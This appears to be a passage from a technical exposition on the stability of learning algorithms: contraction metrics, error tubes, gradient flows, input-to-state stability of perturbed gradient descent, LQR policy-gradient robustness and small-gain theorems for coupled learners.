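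Let the squared length of the gap be $\delta x^\top M(x,t)\,\delta x$. The symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$ is the metric, and it may change with the state, so that a gap of the same ordinary size counts for more in some places than in others. The system contracts at rate $\lambda > 0$ if, at every state and time,

$$\dot M + Df^\top M + M\,Df \preceq -2\lambda M,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory and $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is never negative as a quadratic form.

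By the product rule, the squared length of a gap changes at the rate $\delta x^\top(\dot M + Df^\top M + M\,Df)\,\delta x$, which is at most $-2\lambda$ times the squared length. Every tiny gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If two starting points are far apart, we join them by the shortest curve in the metric and let every point of the curve move with the system. The curve is made up of tiny gaps, so its length satisfies $L(t) \le e^{-\lambda t}L(0)$, and the distance between its ends can't exceed its length. If $M \succeq \underline m I$ for some constant $\underline m > 0$, the ordinary distance between the ends is at most $L(t)/\sqrt{\underline m}$.

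The assumption that $M$ is bounded below by a positive constant is easy to overlook. For $\dot x = 1$ with $M = e^{-2x}$, the Jacobian is zero and $\dot M = -2M$, so the contraction inequality holds with $\lambda = 1$. But every trajectory goes to infinity, and the gaps between trajectories never change. The inequality holds only because $M$ decays to zero along each trajectory.

### Choosing a metric, and the error tube

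Consider again the linear system with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In the ordinary norm, $M = I$, the condition concerns the largest eigenvalue of $(A + A^\top)/2$. This is $+1$, so a gap in the direction $(1,1)$ initially grows and there is no contraction. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(1, c)$, errors in the second parameter count $\sqrt c$ times as much. In the rescaled coordinates the coupling of 4 becomes $4/\sqrt c$, and the rate is

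$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt c}.$$

For $c = 100$ the rate is 0.8. The squared length is the function $V_c$ from the previous section, applied to the difference between two trajectories. Increasing $c$ brings the rate as close to 1 as we like, and no metric gives a faster rate. Jafarpour and colleagues show that the eigenvalue with the largest real part, here −1, determines the best rate over all weighted norms.

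Contraction also limits what a disturbance can do. Suppose the true system is $\dot x = f(x,t) + d(t)$, and that $D$ is the largest size of $d$ in the metric. Compare a disturbed trajectory with an undisturbed one. The curve between them shrinks at rate $\lambda$ while the disturbance stretches it by at most $D$ per unit of time, so

$$\dot L \le -\lambda L + D, \qquad L(t) \le e^{-\lambda t}L(0) + \frac{D}{\lambda}\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\bigr).$$

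The disturbed trajectory ends up in a tube of radius $D/\lambda$ around the undisturbed one. For $c = 100$ and $D = 1$, the radius is 1.25.

This radius is in the units of the metric. A disturbance of ordinary size 1 that acts on the second parameter has size 10 in the metric, which makes the radius 12.5. In general, if $M$ lies between $\underline m I$ and $\overline m I$, the ordinary radius is $\sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}$ times the disturbance size divided by the rate, a bound that Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, derive for nonlinear systems. A faster rate can therefore come with a wider tube:

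| $c$ | Rate | Ordinary tube radius, disturbance of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 21.2 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 102 |

The narrowest tube in this family has radius 8. A constant disturbance of size 1 can move the equilibrium by at most 4.24, so even the best choice of $c$ overestimates this displacement by nearly a factor of two.

In discrete time, if each step multiplies distances by at most $\rho$ and adds an error of at most $D$, the tube has radius $D/(1-\rho)$. For $c = 100$ and steps of size 0.1, $\rho = 0.92$ and $D = 0.1$, so the radius is again about 1.25.

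### What contraction adds to a Lyapunov function, and what it costs

The tube argument can prove boundedness even when no equilibrium is known or none exists. The constant path $x = 0$ is a trajectory of the system $\dot x = f(x,t)$ once the disturbance $-f(0,t)$ is added. If the size of $f(0,t)$ in the metric never exceeds $D$, the tube argument implies that every trajectory of the original system ends up within $D/\lambda$ of zero.

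A bound of this kind is necessary when the dynamics change over time. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example $\dot x = -x + e^t$, which contracts at rate 1 in the ordinary norm. Its trajectories approach each other, but they all grow like $e^t/2$. If the dynamics don't depend on time and the metric is bounded away from zero, contraction guarantees an equilibrium, so trajectories stay bounded.

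Contraction also bounds the error when the minimum of the loss moves. If the minimum moves no faster than $R$ and gradient descent contracts at rate $\lambda$, the parameters eventually follow it with an error of at most $R/\lambda$. For the quadratic with curvature 4 and a minimum moving steadily at speed 1, the lag settles at exactly 0.25.

In return, one has to control every pair of trajectories, and some stable systems fail that test. Tsukamoto and colleagues consider

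$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1^2 - x_2.$$

The cross terms cancel in the derivative of $V = \|x\|^2/2$, so $\dot V = -2V$ and every trajectory decays exponentially to zero. But two trajectories that start very close together near $(0, 10)$ can move about 800 times further apart before they converge. Near $(0, K)$ the factor is $e^{K-1}/K$, which grows without bound as $K$ increases. So the system is not globally contracting in any metric that stays between two fixed multiples of the ordinary one, even though $V$ is a valid Lyapunov function.

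The other difficulty is finding the metric. Lohmiller and Slotine (2005), in *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis*, acknowledged that contraction analysis relies on a suitable metric and looked for ways to simplify or avoid computing it. The search is better structured than that for a Lyapunov function, because the squared length is always quadratic in the gap. Only the matrix $M$ is unknown, and for a fixed rate the condition is convex in $M$. For a linear system, any solution $P$ of the Lyapunov equation works. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares software can again search for $M$, within the same limits on size and with an outer loop that tries different rates. Neural networks can also represent the metric, but it must then be verified.

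### Gradient descent as a contracting system

For the gradient flow $\dot x = -\nabla J(x)$, the Jacobian is $-\nabla^2 J(x)$, minus the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With $M = I$, the contraction condition becomes $\nabla^2 J(x) \succeq \lambda I$, which defines strong convexity. Gradient flow therefore contracts in the Euclidean norm exactly when the loss is strongly convex, at a rate equal to the smallest curvature.

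Other metrics extend this to some non-convex losses. Wensing and Slotine (2018), in *Beyond Convexity*, give the example

$$J(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1^2x_2^2, \qquad M(x) = \begin{bmatrix} 2 + x_1^2 & -x_1x_2 \\ -x_1x_2 & 2 + x_2^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

in which gradient flow contracts at rate 2. At the point $(2,2)$ the curvatures are 26 and −6, so two nearby trajectories separated in the direction $(1,-1)$ initially move apart at rate 6 in ordinary distance. This stretching alone would make their squared length in the metric grow at 12 times its present value. But both trajectories are moving towards the origin, where $M$ gives that direction less weight, and this contributes −16 times. The net rate is −4 times, or −2 for the length itself.

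Wensing and Slotine state that gradient flow converges to a unique global minimum if it contracts in some metric. This requires the lower bound on $M$, which their statement omits. Without that bound, the system $\dot x = 1$ from above is a counterexample, because it is the gradient flow of $J = -x$, which has no minimum.

A varying learning rate calls for one more device. Let $\dot x = -p(x,t)\nabla J(x)$, where $J$ is strongly convex with constant $\lambda$ and the learning rate $p$ never falls below $p_{\min} > 0$. This system may not contract, because $p$ depends on $x$. Wensing and Slotine instead take the trajectory $x(t)$ as given and study an auxiliary system,

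$$\dot y = -p(x(t),t)\,\nabla J(y).$$

Here $p$ depends only on time, so the auxiliary system contracts at rate $\lambda p_{\min}$. Both $y = x(t)$ and $y = x^*$ solve it, so $x(t)$ approaches the minimum $x^*$ at that rate. The lower bound on $p$ excludes learning rates that decay to zero, such as the factor $e^{-t}$ that left an error of 37% in the previous section.

### Several minima

A system with more than one equilibrium can't contract globally, because the distance between two equilibria never changes. If the loss has more than one isolated minimum, no metric that depends only on the state can even keep distances from growing. For example, the loss $J = (x^2-1)^2/4$ has minima at −1 and 1, and two trajectories that start on either side of zero end up at different minima, however close together they start.

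Contraction can still hold within one valley. For $x \ge 0.8$ the curvature $3x^2 - 1$ is at least 0.92, and at $x = 0.8$ the gradient flow moves into this region at speed 0.288. Trajectories that start in the region therefore stay there and converge to each other at rate 0.92. The tube bound also holds for any disturbance smaller than 0.288, because such a disturbance can't push a trajectory out of the region.

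A local proof needs a region of fixed size. Wensing and Slotine warn about $\dot x = -x + tx^3$, which contracts at rate 1 at the origin at all times. A trajectory that starts at 0.2 at time 0 converges to zero, but one that starts at 0.2 at time 100 goes to infinity, because the region of contraction has shrunk by then.

A system is weakly contracting if distances between trajectories never grow but need not shrink, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. For weakly contracting systems that do not depend on time, with distance measured in a fixed norm, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that either there is an equilibrium and every trajectory is bounded, or there is none and every trajectory is unbounded. If there is an equilibrium, trajectories are bounded because their distance to it never grows. Conversely, the paper shows that if one trajectory is bounded, there is a bounded convex set that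 trajectories can't leave, and any such set contains an equilibrium.

The gradient flow of every convex loss contracts weakly, so it stays bounded exactly when the loss has a minimum. The classification loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$ from the previous section has no minimum, so its parameter is unbounded. Adding a penalty of $0.005x^2$, a form of weight decay, creates a minimum near $x = 3.36$ and gives a contraction rate of at least 0.01.

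Weak contraction doesn't guarantee convergence. The rotation $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1$ preserves Euclidean distances, and its trajectories circle forever. But if a weakly contracting system has a metric that stays between two positive constants and an equilibrium that attracts all nearby trajectories, that equilibrium attracts every trajectory. Wensing and Slotine explain this with a rope stretched from the equilibrium to a distant starting point. The part near the equilibrium keeps getting shorter and no other part can get longer, so the far end is eventually pulled in.

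They also prove that if a gradient flow is weakly contracting and has at least one bounded trajectory, every local minimum is global and the global minima form a connected set. Training often finds such connected minima in networks with more parameters than data. But the losses of these networks usually also have saddle points, and trajectories separate near a saddle, so the theorem can apply only in regions without saddle points.

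A different way to relax the condition is to ignore some directions altogether. A seminorm is like a norm but may be zero for vectors other than zero. Suppose two learners keep moving towards each other's parameter while each also receives a constant push:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_1 + b_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2 + b_2.$$

The seminorm $|x_1 - x_2|$ measures only disagreement, and in it the system contracts at rate 2. With pushes of 1 and 0, the disagreement settles at 0.5 while the average of the two parameters grows by 0.5 per unit of time. De Pasquale, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Seminorms, Ergodic Coefficients and Semicontraction Theory*, develop the theory for consensus algorithms of this kind and for Markov chains. (They call the property semicontraction, a word that Wensing and Slotine use for weak contraction.)

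Boundedness in the direction a seminorm ignores needs its own proof, even if motion in that direction stops when the seminorm is zero. In an example by Jafarpour and colleagues, $\dot x_1 = -x_1$ and $\dot x_2 = x_1x_2^2$, the seminorm $|x_1|$ contracts at rate 1 and every point with $x_1 = 0$ is an equilibrium, yet the trajectory $(e^{-t}, e^t)$ is unbounded. They show that if the system is also weakly contracting in a full norm, and the seminorm ignores only directions along a subspace of equilibria, then every trajectory converges to one of those equilibria and so stays bounded.

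### Combining contracting parts

Large learning systems consist of smaller ones, and contraction carries over to some combinations. If two update directions contract in the same metric, and that metric doesn't depend on time, their sum contracts in it at the sum of the two rates. The metric really has to be the same. The matrix $A$ above contracts at rate 0.8 in $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, and its transpose contracts at the same rate in $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$. Their sum is

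$$A + A^\top = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 4 \\ 4 & -2 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of $+2$. Two learning rules that are each stable alone can therefore diverge when a program applies both to the same parameters.

In a cascade, the first part influences the second, but the second doesn't influence the first. The combination contracts if both parts do and the influence is bounded, meaning that a small change in the first part's state changes the second part's velocity by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Wensing and Slotine give the combined rate as the smaller of the two parts' rates, in a metric that puts the two original metrics side by side. This is too optimistic, because $A$ is a cascade of two parts with rate 1, and its side-by-side metric is the ordinary norm, in which it doesn't contract at all. The first part of the cascade needs extra weight, as in $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$,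 and with enough weight the rate comes arbitrarily close to the smaller one.

A cascade also allows a sharper tube. Tsukamoto and colleagues bound the error in the first part of the cascade, then treat that error as a disturbance to the second part. If a disturbance of size 1 acts on the second parameter of $A$, that parameter ends up within 1 of its undisturbed path. Its error enters the first parameter with a factor of 4, so the first parameter ends up within 4 of its own undisturbed path. A constant disturbance produces exactly these errors, whereas the best single metric in the table gave a bound of 8.

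Feedback is harder, because each part amplifies the other's errors. Let the parts contract at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and let $g_{12}$ and $g_{21}$ bound how strongly each responds to the other. The gaps then satisfy

$$\dot L_1 \le -\lambda_1L_1 + g_{12}L_2, \qquad \dot L_2 \le -\lambda_2L_2 + g_{21}L_1,$$

and both decay if $g_{12}\,g_{21} < \lambda_1\lambda_2$, which engineers call a small-gain condition. If the zero in $A$ becomes $g > 0$, the condition is $4g < 1$. The eigenvalues are $-1 \pm 2\sqrt g$, so in this case the limit of 0.25 is exact.

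The condition ignores signs, so it can be far too strict. With $g = -4$ the product of the couplings has size 16, but the two cross terms cancel in the squared length, and the system contracts at rate 1 in the ordinary norm. Wensing and Slotine prove that this works for any pair of gradient systems whose couplings are opposite up to a constant factor, as in some two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The cancellation holds only in continuous time. With discrete steps, this example diverges for any step size above 2/17 (about 0.12), although each part alone stays bounded for steps up to 2.

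A plant and a controller that learns online form a feedback loop. Slowing the learner down doesn't help this loop satisfy the small-gain condition. A learner that runs ten times slower responds ten times less to the plant, but it also contracts ten times more slowly, so both sides of the inequality fall by the same factor.

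## Bounding the effect of persistent errors with input-to-state stability

Learning rules rarely receive exact updates. A gradient estimated from a few experiments is slightly wrong at every step, and a second learning program may keep moving the target. A Lyapunov function for the exact rule doesn't settle what these errors do, because in a nonlinear system a small error can have an unlimited effect. Take

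$$\dot x = -x + (x^2+1)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the error. With $u = 0$ the state decays exponentially. With $u = 1$, a trajectory that starts at zero reaches infinity at time 2.42. Smaller errors need a larger start: with $u = 0.1$, every trajectory that starts above 9.9 escapes. Even an error that fades away can do this. In the lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, the control theorist Eduardo Sontag uses the input $u = 1/\sqrt{2t+2}$, for which $x = \sqrt{2t+2}$ is a solution. The error converges to zero while the state grows without bound.

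Bounded errors always leave the state of a stable linear system bounded, but they can make the state of some stable nonlinear systems grow without bound. In 1989 Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS), a property that rules this out.

### The definition

The definition uses three classes of comparison functions:

- A class $\mathcal K$ function is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero, like $r/(1+r)$.
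- A class $\mathcal K_\infty$ function also grows without limit, like $\sqrt r$.
- A class $\mathcal{KL}$ function $\beta(r,t)$ is of class $\mathcal K$ in $r$ and decreases to zero as $t$ grows, like $re^{-t}$.

A system is ISS if there are functions $\beta$ in $\mathcal{KL}$ and $\gamma$ in $\mathcal K_\infty$ such that, for every start and every bounded input,

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|,\,t) + \gamma\Bigl(\sup_s \|u(s)\|\Bigr).$$

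The first term bounds the effect of the starting point, which fades over time, and the second bounds the lasting effect of the largest error, where $\gamma$ is the gain. For gradient descent on $2x^2$ with step size 0.4 and gradient errors of at most $E$, the bound is $|x_k| \le 0.6^k|x_0| + E$.

The error tube of a contracting system is also an ISS bound, with a gain proportional to the error, but ISS also allows nonlinear gains. For example, the state of $\dot x = -x^3 + u$ ends up within $|u|^{1/3}$ of zero, so an error of 0.001 can displace it by 0.1, and an error of 1,000 by only 10. This system does not contract at any fixed rate in ordinary distance, because its pull toward zero is too weak near zero.

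The definition only requires that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exist. Sontag explains in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that this makes ISS independent of the choice of coordinates, even under nonlinear changes. But it also means that a proof of ISS may give an enormous gain, or no usable formula for the gain.

Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that ISS is equivalent to having a robustness margin that grows without limit, meaning that for some $\rho$ in $\mathcal K_\infty$, the system remains stable under every state-dependent error of size at most $\rho(\|x\|)$. The opening example has no such margin, because the error that cancels its pull towards zero, $x/(x^2+1)$, shrinks from 0.099 at $x = 10$ to 0.001 at $x = 1{,}000$.

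If the system contains a controller, one can sometimes redesign it to obtain ISS. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = x + (x^2+1)u$. The controller $u = -2x/(x^2+1)$ turns it into $\dot x = -x$, but an error $d$ in the control signal brings back the opening example. Subtracting a further $x$ from the control signal gives

$$\dot x = -2x - x^3 + (x^2+1)\,d.$$

The cubic term now outweighs the error at large $x$. With a constant error of 1, the state settles at 0.57 from every starting point. Sontag's 1989 theorem guarantees such a redesign whenever a feedback controller can stabilize the plant and the control signal enters the plant's equation linearly.

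### Checking ISS with a Lyapunov function

An ISS-Lyapunov function $V$ meets the same conditions as a global Lyapunov function, except that instead of $\dot V \le 0$ it satisfies

$$\dot V \le -\alpha(\|x\|) + \gamma(\|u\|)$$

for some $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ in $\mathcal K_\infty$. $V$ may increase, but only while the error is large compared with the state. Sontag and Wang proved that a system is ISS if and only if it has such a function.

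*Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (Sontag, 2021) gives a short proof of the direction needed in practice. The proof first rewrites $\alpha$ as a function of $V$. Whenever $\alpha(V)$ exceeds $2\gamma(\|u\|)$, $V$ decreases at a rate of at least $\alpha(V)/2$. $V$ therefore falls until $\alpha(V)$ reaches twice the largest value of $\gamma(\|u\|)$, and $\alpha(V)$ can't rise above that level again.

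For $\dot x = -x^3 + u$, take $V = x^2/2$. Then

$$\dot V = -x^4 + xu \le -\tfrac34 x^4 + \tfrac34 |u|^{4/3},$$

so $V$ decreases whenever $|x| > |u|^{1/3}$, which is the bound stated above.

The proof needs $\alpha$ to grow without limit. Otherwise a large enough error exceeds the decrease at every distance, and only weaker guarantees are available.

**Integral ISS** bounds the state by the accumulated error instead of the largest one:

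$$\alpha(\|x(t)\|) \le \beta(\|x(0)\|,\,t) + \int_0^t \gamma(\|u(s)\|)\,ds.$$

In Sontag's example, $\dot x = -\arctan x + u$, the pull towards zero never exceeds $\pi/2$, about 1.57, so a constant error of $u = 2$ drives the state to infinity. The state stays bounded if the integral of the error's magnitude is finite, but when an error persists forever, that integral usually keeps growing and the bound becomes useless.

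**Small-disturbance ISS** requires the original ISS bound to hold from every starting point, but only for errors smaller than some fixed $d$. The arctangent example satisfies it with $d = \pi/2$. A constant error of 1 shifts its resting point to 1.56, and an error of 1.5 shifts it to 14.1.

It is important that the start remains arbitrary. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, contrast this with local ISS, which restricts both the error and the start. Their example is

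$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{2x_k}{1+x_k^2} + w_k.$$

Without errors, every trajectory converges to zero. But the pull toward zero weakens with distance, so a constant error of 0.01 exceeds it above $x = 200$, and trajectories that start there drift to infinity. A smaller constant error raises this threshold but doesn't remove it.

### Gradient descent with a wrong gradient

Now let a program minimize a loss $J$ with the update

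$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta_k\bigl(\nabla J(z_k) + e_k\bigr),$$

where $e_k$ is the error in the gradient. Cui and colleagues make no assumption about the error except its size, so it may be a rounding error, a bias or a deliberate attack. They also don't require the loss to be convex. They assume that it has a single global minimizer and grows without limit towards the edge of its domain, and that its gradient changes at a limited rate $L$. The step size must be at most $1/L$ and stay above some positive minimum.

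The guarantee then depends on how the size of the gradient compares with the gap $r$ between the present loss and the lowest loss. The Polyak-Lojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the gap. Cui and colleagues replace it with the more general condition $\|\nabla J\| \ge \alpha(r)$:

| Lower bound $\alpha(r)$ | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $c\sqrt r$, the PL condition | Exponential ISS: the effect of the start fades exponentially | $2z^2$ |
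| Increasing without limit ($\mathcal K_\infty$) | ISS: bounded errors of any size are tolerable | $z^4/4$ |
| Increasing up to a ceiling ($\mathcal K$) | Small-disturbance ISS | $\sqrt{1+z^2}-1$ |
| Positive for $r > 0$, but may fall back towards zero | Integral ISS | $\log(1+z^2)$ |

The last row, integral ISS, is a weak result. In discrete time, it holds exactly when every trajectory of the error-free rule converges stably, so it adds nothing to an ordinary Lyapunov proof. The drifting example above comes from the loss $\log(1+z^2)$, whose gradient is $2z/(1+z^2)$.

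The proof for the other rows comes down to one calculation. Write $g$ for the true gradient. The smoothness inequality from the section on Lyapunov functions, with a step size of at most $1/L$, gives

$$J(z_{k+1}) \le J(z_k) - \eta\, g^\top(g+e) + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g+e\|^2 = J(z_k) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|g\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|e\|^2.$$

The products of $g$ and $e$ cancel, so the loss falls whenever the gradient is larger than the error. If the error is at most $\alpha(r)/2$, the loss falls by at least $\tfrac38\eta\,\alpha(r)^2$. Let $E$ be the largest error. The loss keeps falling until $\alpha(r) \le 2E$, and a single step from inside that region can raise it by at most $\eta E^2/2$. If $\alpha$ is unbounded, such a region exists for every $E$. If $\alpha$ is bounded, the argument works only when $2E$ is below its supremum.

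When the rate $L$ has no global limit, Cui and colleagues use the largest rate among points whose loss is no higher than the current loss. They must then show that a step stays in this set, because $L$ would not apply outside it. Suppose the step's straight path first reached the set's boundary before its length was $1/L$. The inequality holds up to that point, so the loss there would be strictly below its starting value. But the loss on the boundary equals the starting value, which is a contradiction.

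For the quartic loss $z^4/4$, this means using a smaller step size farther from the minimum. Starting from 5, the iteration diverged with a fixed step size of 0.1. If the step size is instead the smaller of 0.1 and $1/(3z^2)$, the first step reaches 3.33 and the iteration converges.

### A loss that tolerates only small errors

The loss $J(z) = \sqrt{1+z^2} - 1$ behaves like a parabola near zero and like $|z|$ far away. Its gradient is $z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$, which never reaches 1 in size, and $L = 1$. In terms of the gap, the gradient's size is

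$$\alpha(r) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^2}},$$

which has a ceiling of 1. If a constant error of size 0.5 pushes $z$ upwards, the true gradient balances it at $0.5/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.58. An error of 0.9 moves the resting point to 2.06, and an error of 0.99 moves it to 7.02.

The gradient is never large enough to balance an error of 1.5. With a step size of 1, $z$ grows by at least 0.5 per step and passes 500 within 1,000 steps. At an error of exactly 1, $z$ grows much more slowly but still without bound. Starting from zero, it reaches about 11 after 1,000 steps and 114 after a million.

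Cui et al.'s theorem, as stated, covers only errors below half the ceiling, which here means below 0.5. The half comes from using $\alpha(r)/2$ in the proof. Replacing it with a fraction close enough to 1 extends the guarantee to any given error below 1 and shrinks the region. For an error of 0.4, the original theorem eventually bounds $|z|$ by about 1.33 (apart from the one-step allowance), while the true resting point is 0.44.

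These bounds depend on the largest error, so they don't cover Gaussian noise, which needs the methods of the next section. They also require a gradient that is non-zero everywhere except at the minimizer. If the loss is flat in some direction, a constant error in that direction makes the parameter drift forever, which was a serious problem in adaptive control.

### Learning a linear-quadratic controller

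The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the main test case for this theory because the best controller is known, so one can compare a learned controller with it. The plant is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with the controller $u = -Kx$, and the cost is the integral of $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ over all future time, with $Q$ and $R$ positive definite. Policy gradient methods adjust the gain $K$ directly by gradient descent on the cost. If $A$ and $B$ are unknown, the gradient must be estimated from experiments, which introduces errors.

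There is no discounting here, so the cost is finite exactly when $K$ stabilizes the plant. These gains form an open set, which is generally not convex. For $A = 0$ and $B = I$ with two states and two inputs, the gains

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 10 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

both stabilize the plant, but their average does not.

Under the gain $K$, the plant follows $\dot x = Mx$ with $M = A - BK$. Averaged over random starting states with identity covariance, the cost is $J(K) = \mathrm{tr}(P_K)$, where $P_K$ comes from a Lyapunov equation for $M$:

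$$M^\top P_K + P_K M = -(Q + K^\top RK).$$

This cost goes to infinity as $K$ approaches the edge of the stabilizing set or grows without limit, so it acts as a barrier. As long as the cost stays bounded along the path of each update, the learner's parameters stay bounded and every controller it produces stabilizes the plant. For linear plants and small enough errors, this partly answers the question Buşoniu and colleagues left open about keeping the plant stable during learning.

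The smallest example is the plant $\dot x = u$ with $Q = R = 1$. Any $k > 0$ stabilizes it, and

$$J(k) = \frac{1+k^2}{2k}, \qquad J'(k) = \frac12\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\Bigr),$$

with the minimum at $k = 1$. The gradient becomes infinite as $k$ approaches zero, but for large $k$ it approaches ½ while the cost keeps growing. Full ISS is therefore out of reach. A constant error of 0.3 that pushes $k$ upwards shifts its resting point to 1.58, and an error of ½ or more sends $k$ to infinity.

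*Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2024) uses a scalar counterexample like the one above to correct the claim in Sontag's 2021 paper that LQR has full ISS. The earlier paper relied on the PL condition holding on every set of gains with bounded cost, but the PL constant can shrink to zero as these sets grow. The 2024 paper also proves that for every continuous-time LQR problem of this form, the gradient's size is at least $r/(b_1r + b_2)$, where the constants depend on the plant and the cost. This lower bound never exceeds $1/b_1$, so it gives small-disturbance ISS. For the scalar plant, $b_1 = 2$, and the limit of ½ is exact.

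### Three update rules

Cui and colleagues proved small-disturbance ISS for three discrete-time methods. Plain policy gradient moves along

$$\nabla J(K) = 2(RK - B^\top P_K)\,Y_K,$$

where $Y_K$ is the integral of $xx^\top$ over the plant's future, averaged over the random starts. This factor becomes very large near the edge of the stabilizing set and can become very small far from it. The natural gradient removes it. The Gauss-Newton method goes further and also removes the scaling by $R$, using the direction $K - R^{-1}B^\top P_K$. For these last two methods, the Lyapunov function is the cost gap plus a weighted squared distance from the best gain.

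The proofs allow very different step sizes. The table applies their formulas to the scalar plant, starting at $k = 10$ and always using the largest step the theorem permits, with no errors:

| Method | Direction | Largest step at $k = 10$ | Steps until $k < 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(k^2-1)/(2k^2)$ | 0.001 | about 5,100 |
| Natural | $(k^2-1)/k$ | 0.047 | 35 |
| Gauss-Newton | $(k^2-1)/(2k)$ | 0.071 | 47 |

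The plain method is so slow because the proof has to allow for the curvature at $k = 0.1$, which is 1,000. The proof has to cover this point because it has the same loss as $k = 10$, even though the iterates never go near it. The other limits are also cautious, since Gauss-Newton with a step size of 1 reaches 1.08 in four steps.

The natural gradient is also more robust when the error is in the natural gradient itself. Its direction $k - 1/k$ grows without limit as $k$ increases, so a constant upward error of 1.5 only moves the resting point to 2. But if a program estimates the plain gradient and multiplies it by $2k$ to get the natural one, it multiplies the error too, and a constant upward error above ½ in the plain gradient still sends $k$ to infinity.

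With all three methods, a discrete update can also jump out of the stabilizing set, whereas a continuous-time trajectory would have to pass through infinite cost to leave it. With the plain method, for example, a step size of 0.1 and a single downward error of 20 take $k$ from 1 to −1, which makes the plant unstable.

Cui and colleagues simulated the three methods on a linearized cart-pole, a 1 kg cart balancing a 0.1 kg pole. They used a step size of 0.01 and perturbed each of the update's four entries with a sum of 100 sine waves with random frequencies, multiplied by a noise level $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, all three methods came close to the best gain and stayed near it; the plain method took about 15,000 iterations to get there and the other two took about 500. With $\sigma = 20$, every method produced a destabilizing gain before reaching its iteration limit.

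The results are consistent with the theorems, as the paper says, but they hardly test them. A sum of 100 such waves has a typical size of 7, so at $\sigma = 1$ the error over four entries is typically around 14. For this plant $1/b_1$ is at most 0.28, so the theorem for the plain method covers only errors of at most 0.14. The successful run had errors about 100 times as large. It probably succeeded because rapidly changing errors of both signs mostly cancel, whereas the proof has to cover errors that always push in the worst direction. Two noise levels on one plant also don't show where the real threshold lies.

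The result also depends on whether the plant is modeled in continuous or discrete time. In *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, Sontag (2025) points out that the cost of a *discrete-time* LQR problem satisfies the PL condition globally, which gives full ISS for the gradient flow. To show why, he discretizes the scalar plant with time step $h$. Only gains between 0 and $2/h$ then stabilize it, so there is a barrier on both sides and the gradient is no longer bounded at large $k$. As $h$ shrinks, the upper barrier moves to infinity and the PL constant goes to zero. When that constant is very small, the guarantee against arbitrary errors may be of little practical use.

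Sontag also describes how writing the gain as a product $k = k_2k_1$, as in a linear network with one hidden layer, can recover the PL condition in continuous time. In the scalar case, the product moves at $k_1^2 + k_2^2$ times the speed of the plain gradient flow. This factor is at least $2|k|$, so it makes up for the weak gradient at large gains. The factorization can introduce a saddle point at $k_1 = k_2 = 0$, near which learning stalls. The difference $k_1^2 - k_2^2$ stays constant under the exact flow, so starting with factors of unequal magnitude keeps the parameters away from the saddle.

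### Two coupled learners

In many learning systems, one learner's error is an input to another. In an actor-critic method, for instance, one part estimates values and another uses these estimates to improve the policy. ISS suits such systems because the bounds it gives for each part can be combined.

When two ISS systems are connected so that only one influences the other, the combination is always ISS. Plain stability isn't enough for this. If the error in the opening example comes from a learner that converges by itself, with $u = e^{-t}$, the state starting from $x = 5$ reaches infinity before time 0.4, long before $u$ has decayed to near zero.

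If the influence runs both ways, one needs the small-gain theorem, which Jiang, Teel and Praly proved for ISS systems in 1994. Let $a$ and $b$ be the largest sizes of the two learners' errors in the long run, after the effect of the start has faded. Suppose the first learner responds to the second with a gain of 0.5, the second responds to the first with a gain of 1.5, and each has an outside error that contributes 1:

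$$a \le 0.5\,b + 1, \qquad b \le 1.5\,a + 1.$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $a \le 0.75a + 1.5$, so $a \le 6$, and then $b \le 10$. The second learner amplifies errors, but a signal that goes once around the loop still shrinks to 0.75 of its size. (To rule out that $a$ and $b$ are infinite, one first applies the same argument to the largest errors over a finite number of steps, with extra terms for the start, and obtains a bound that doesn't depend on that number.)

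If the first gain is 1 instead of 0.5, the product is 1.5 and the substitution gives $a \le 1.5a + 2$. Every non-negative $a$ satisfies this inequality, so it gives no bound. The learners may still be stable, since the theorem, like the small-gain condition for contracting systems, does not account for the signs of their influences.

For nonlinear gains, the condition is $\gamma_1(\gamma_2(s)) < s$ for every $s > 0$, with some margin if there are outside errors. Boundedness alone requires this only for large $s$. For example, suppose that $a \le \sqrt b$ and $b \le 4a$. Small errors can grow around this loop, because $\sqrt{4s} > s$ when $0 < s < 4$, so the learners might never settle. But the inequalities give $a \le 2\sqrt a$, so $a$ is at most 4 and $b$ is at most 16.

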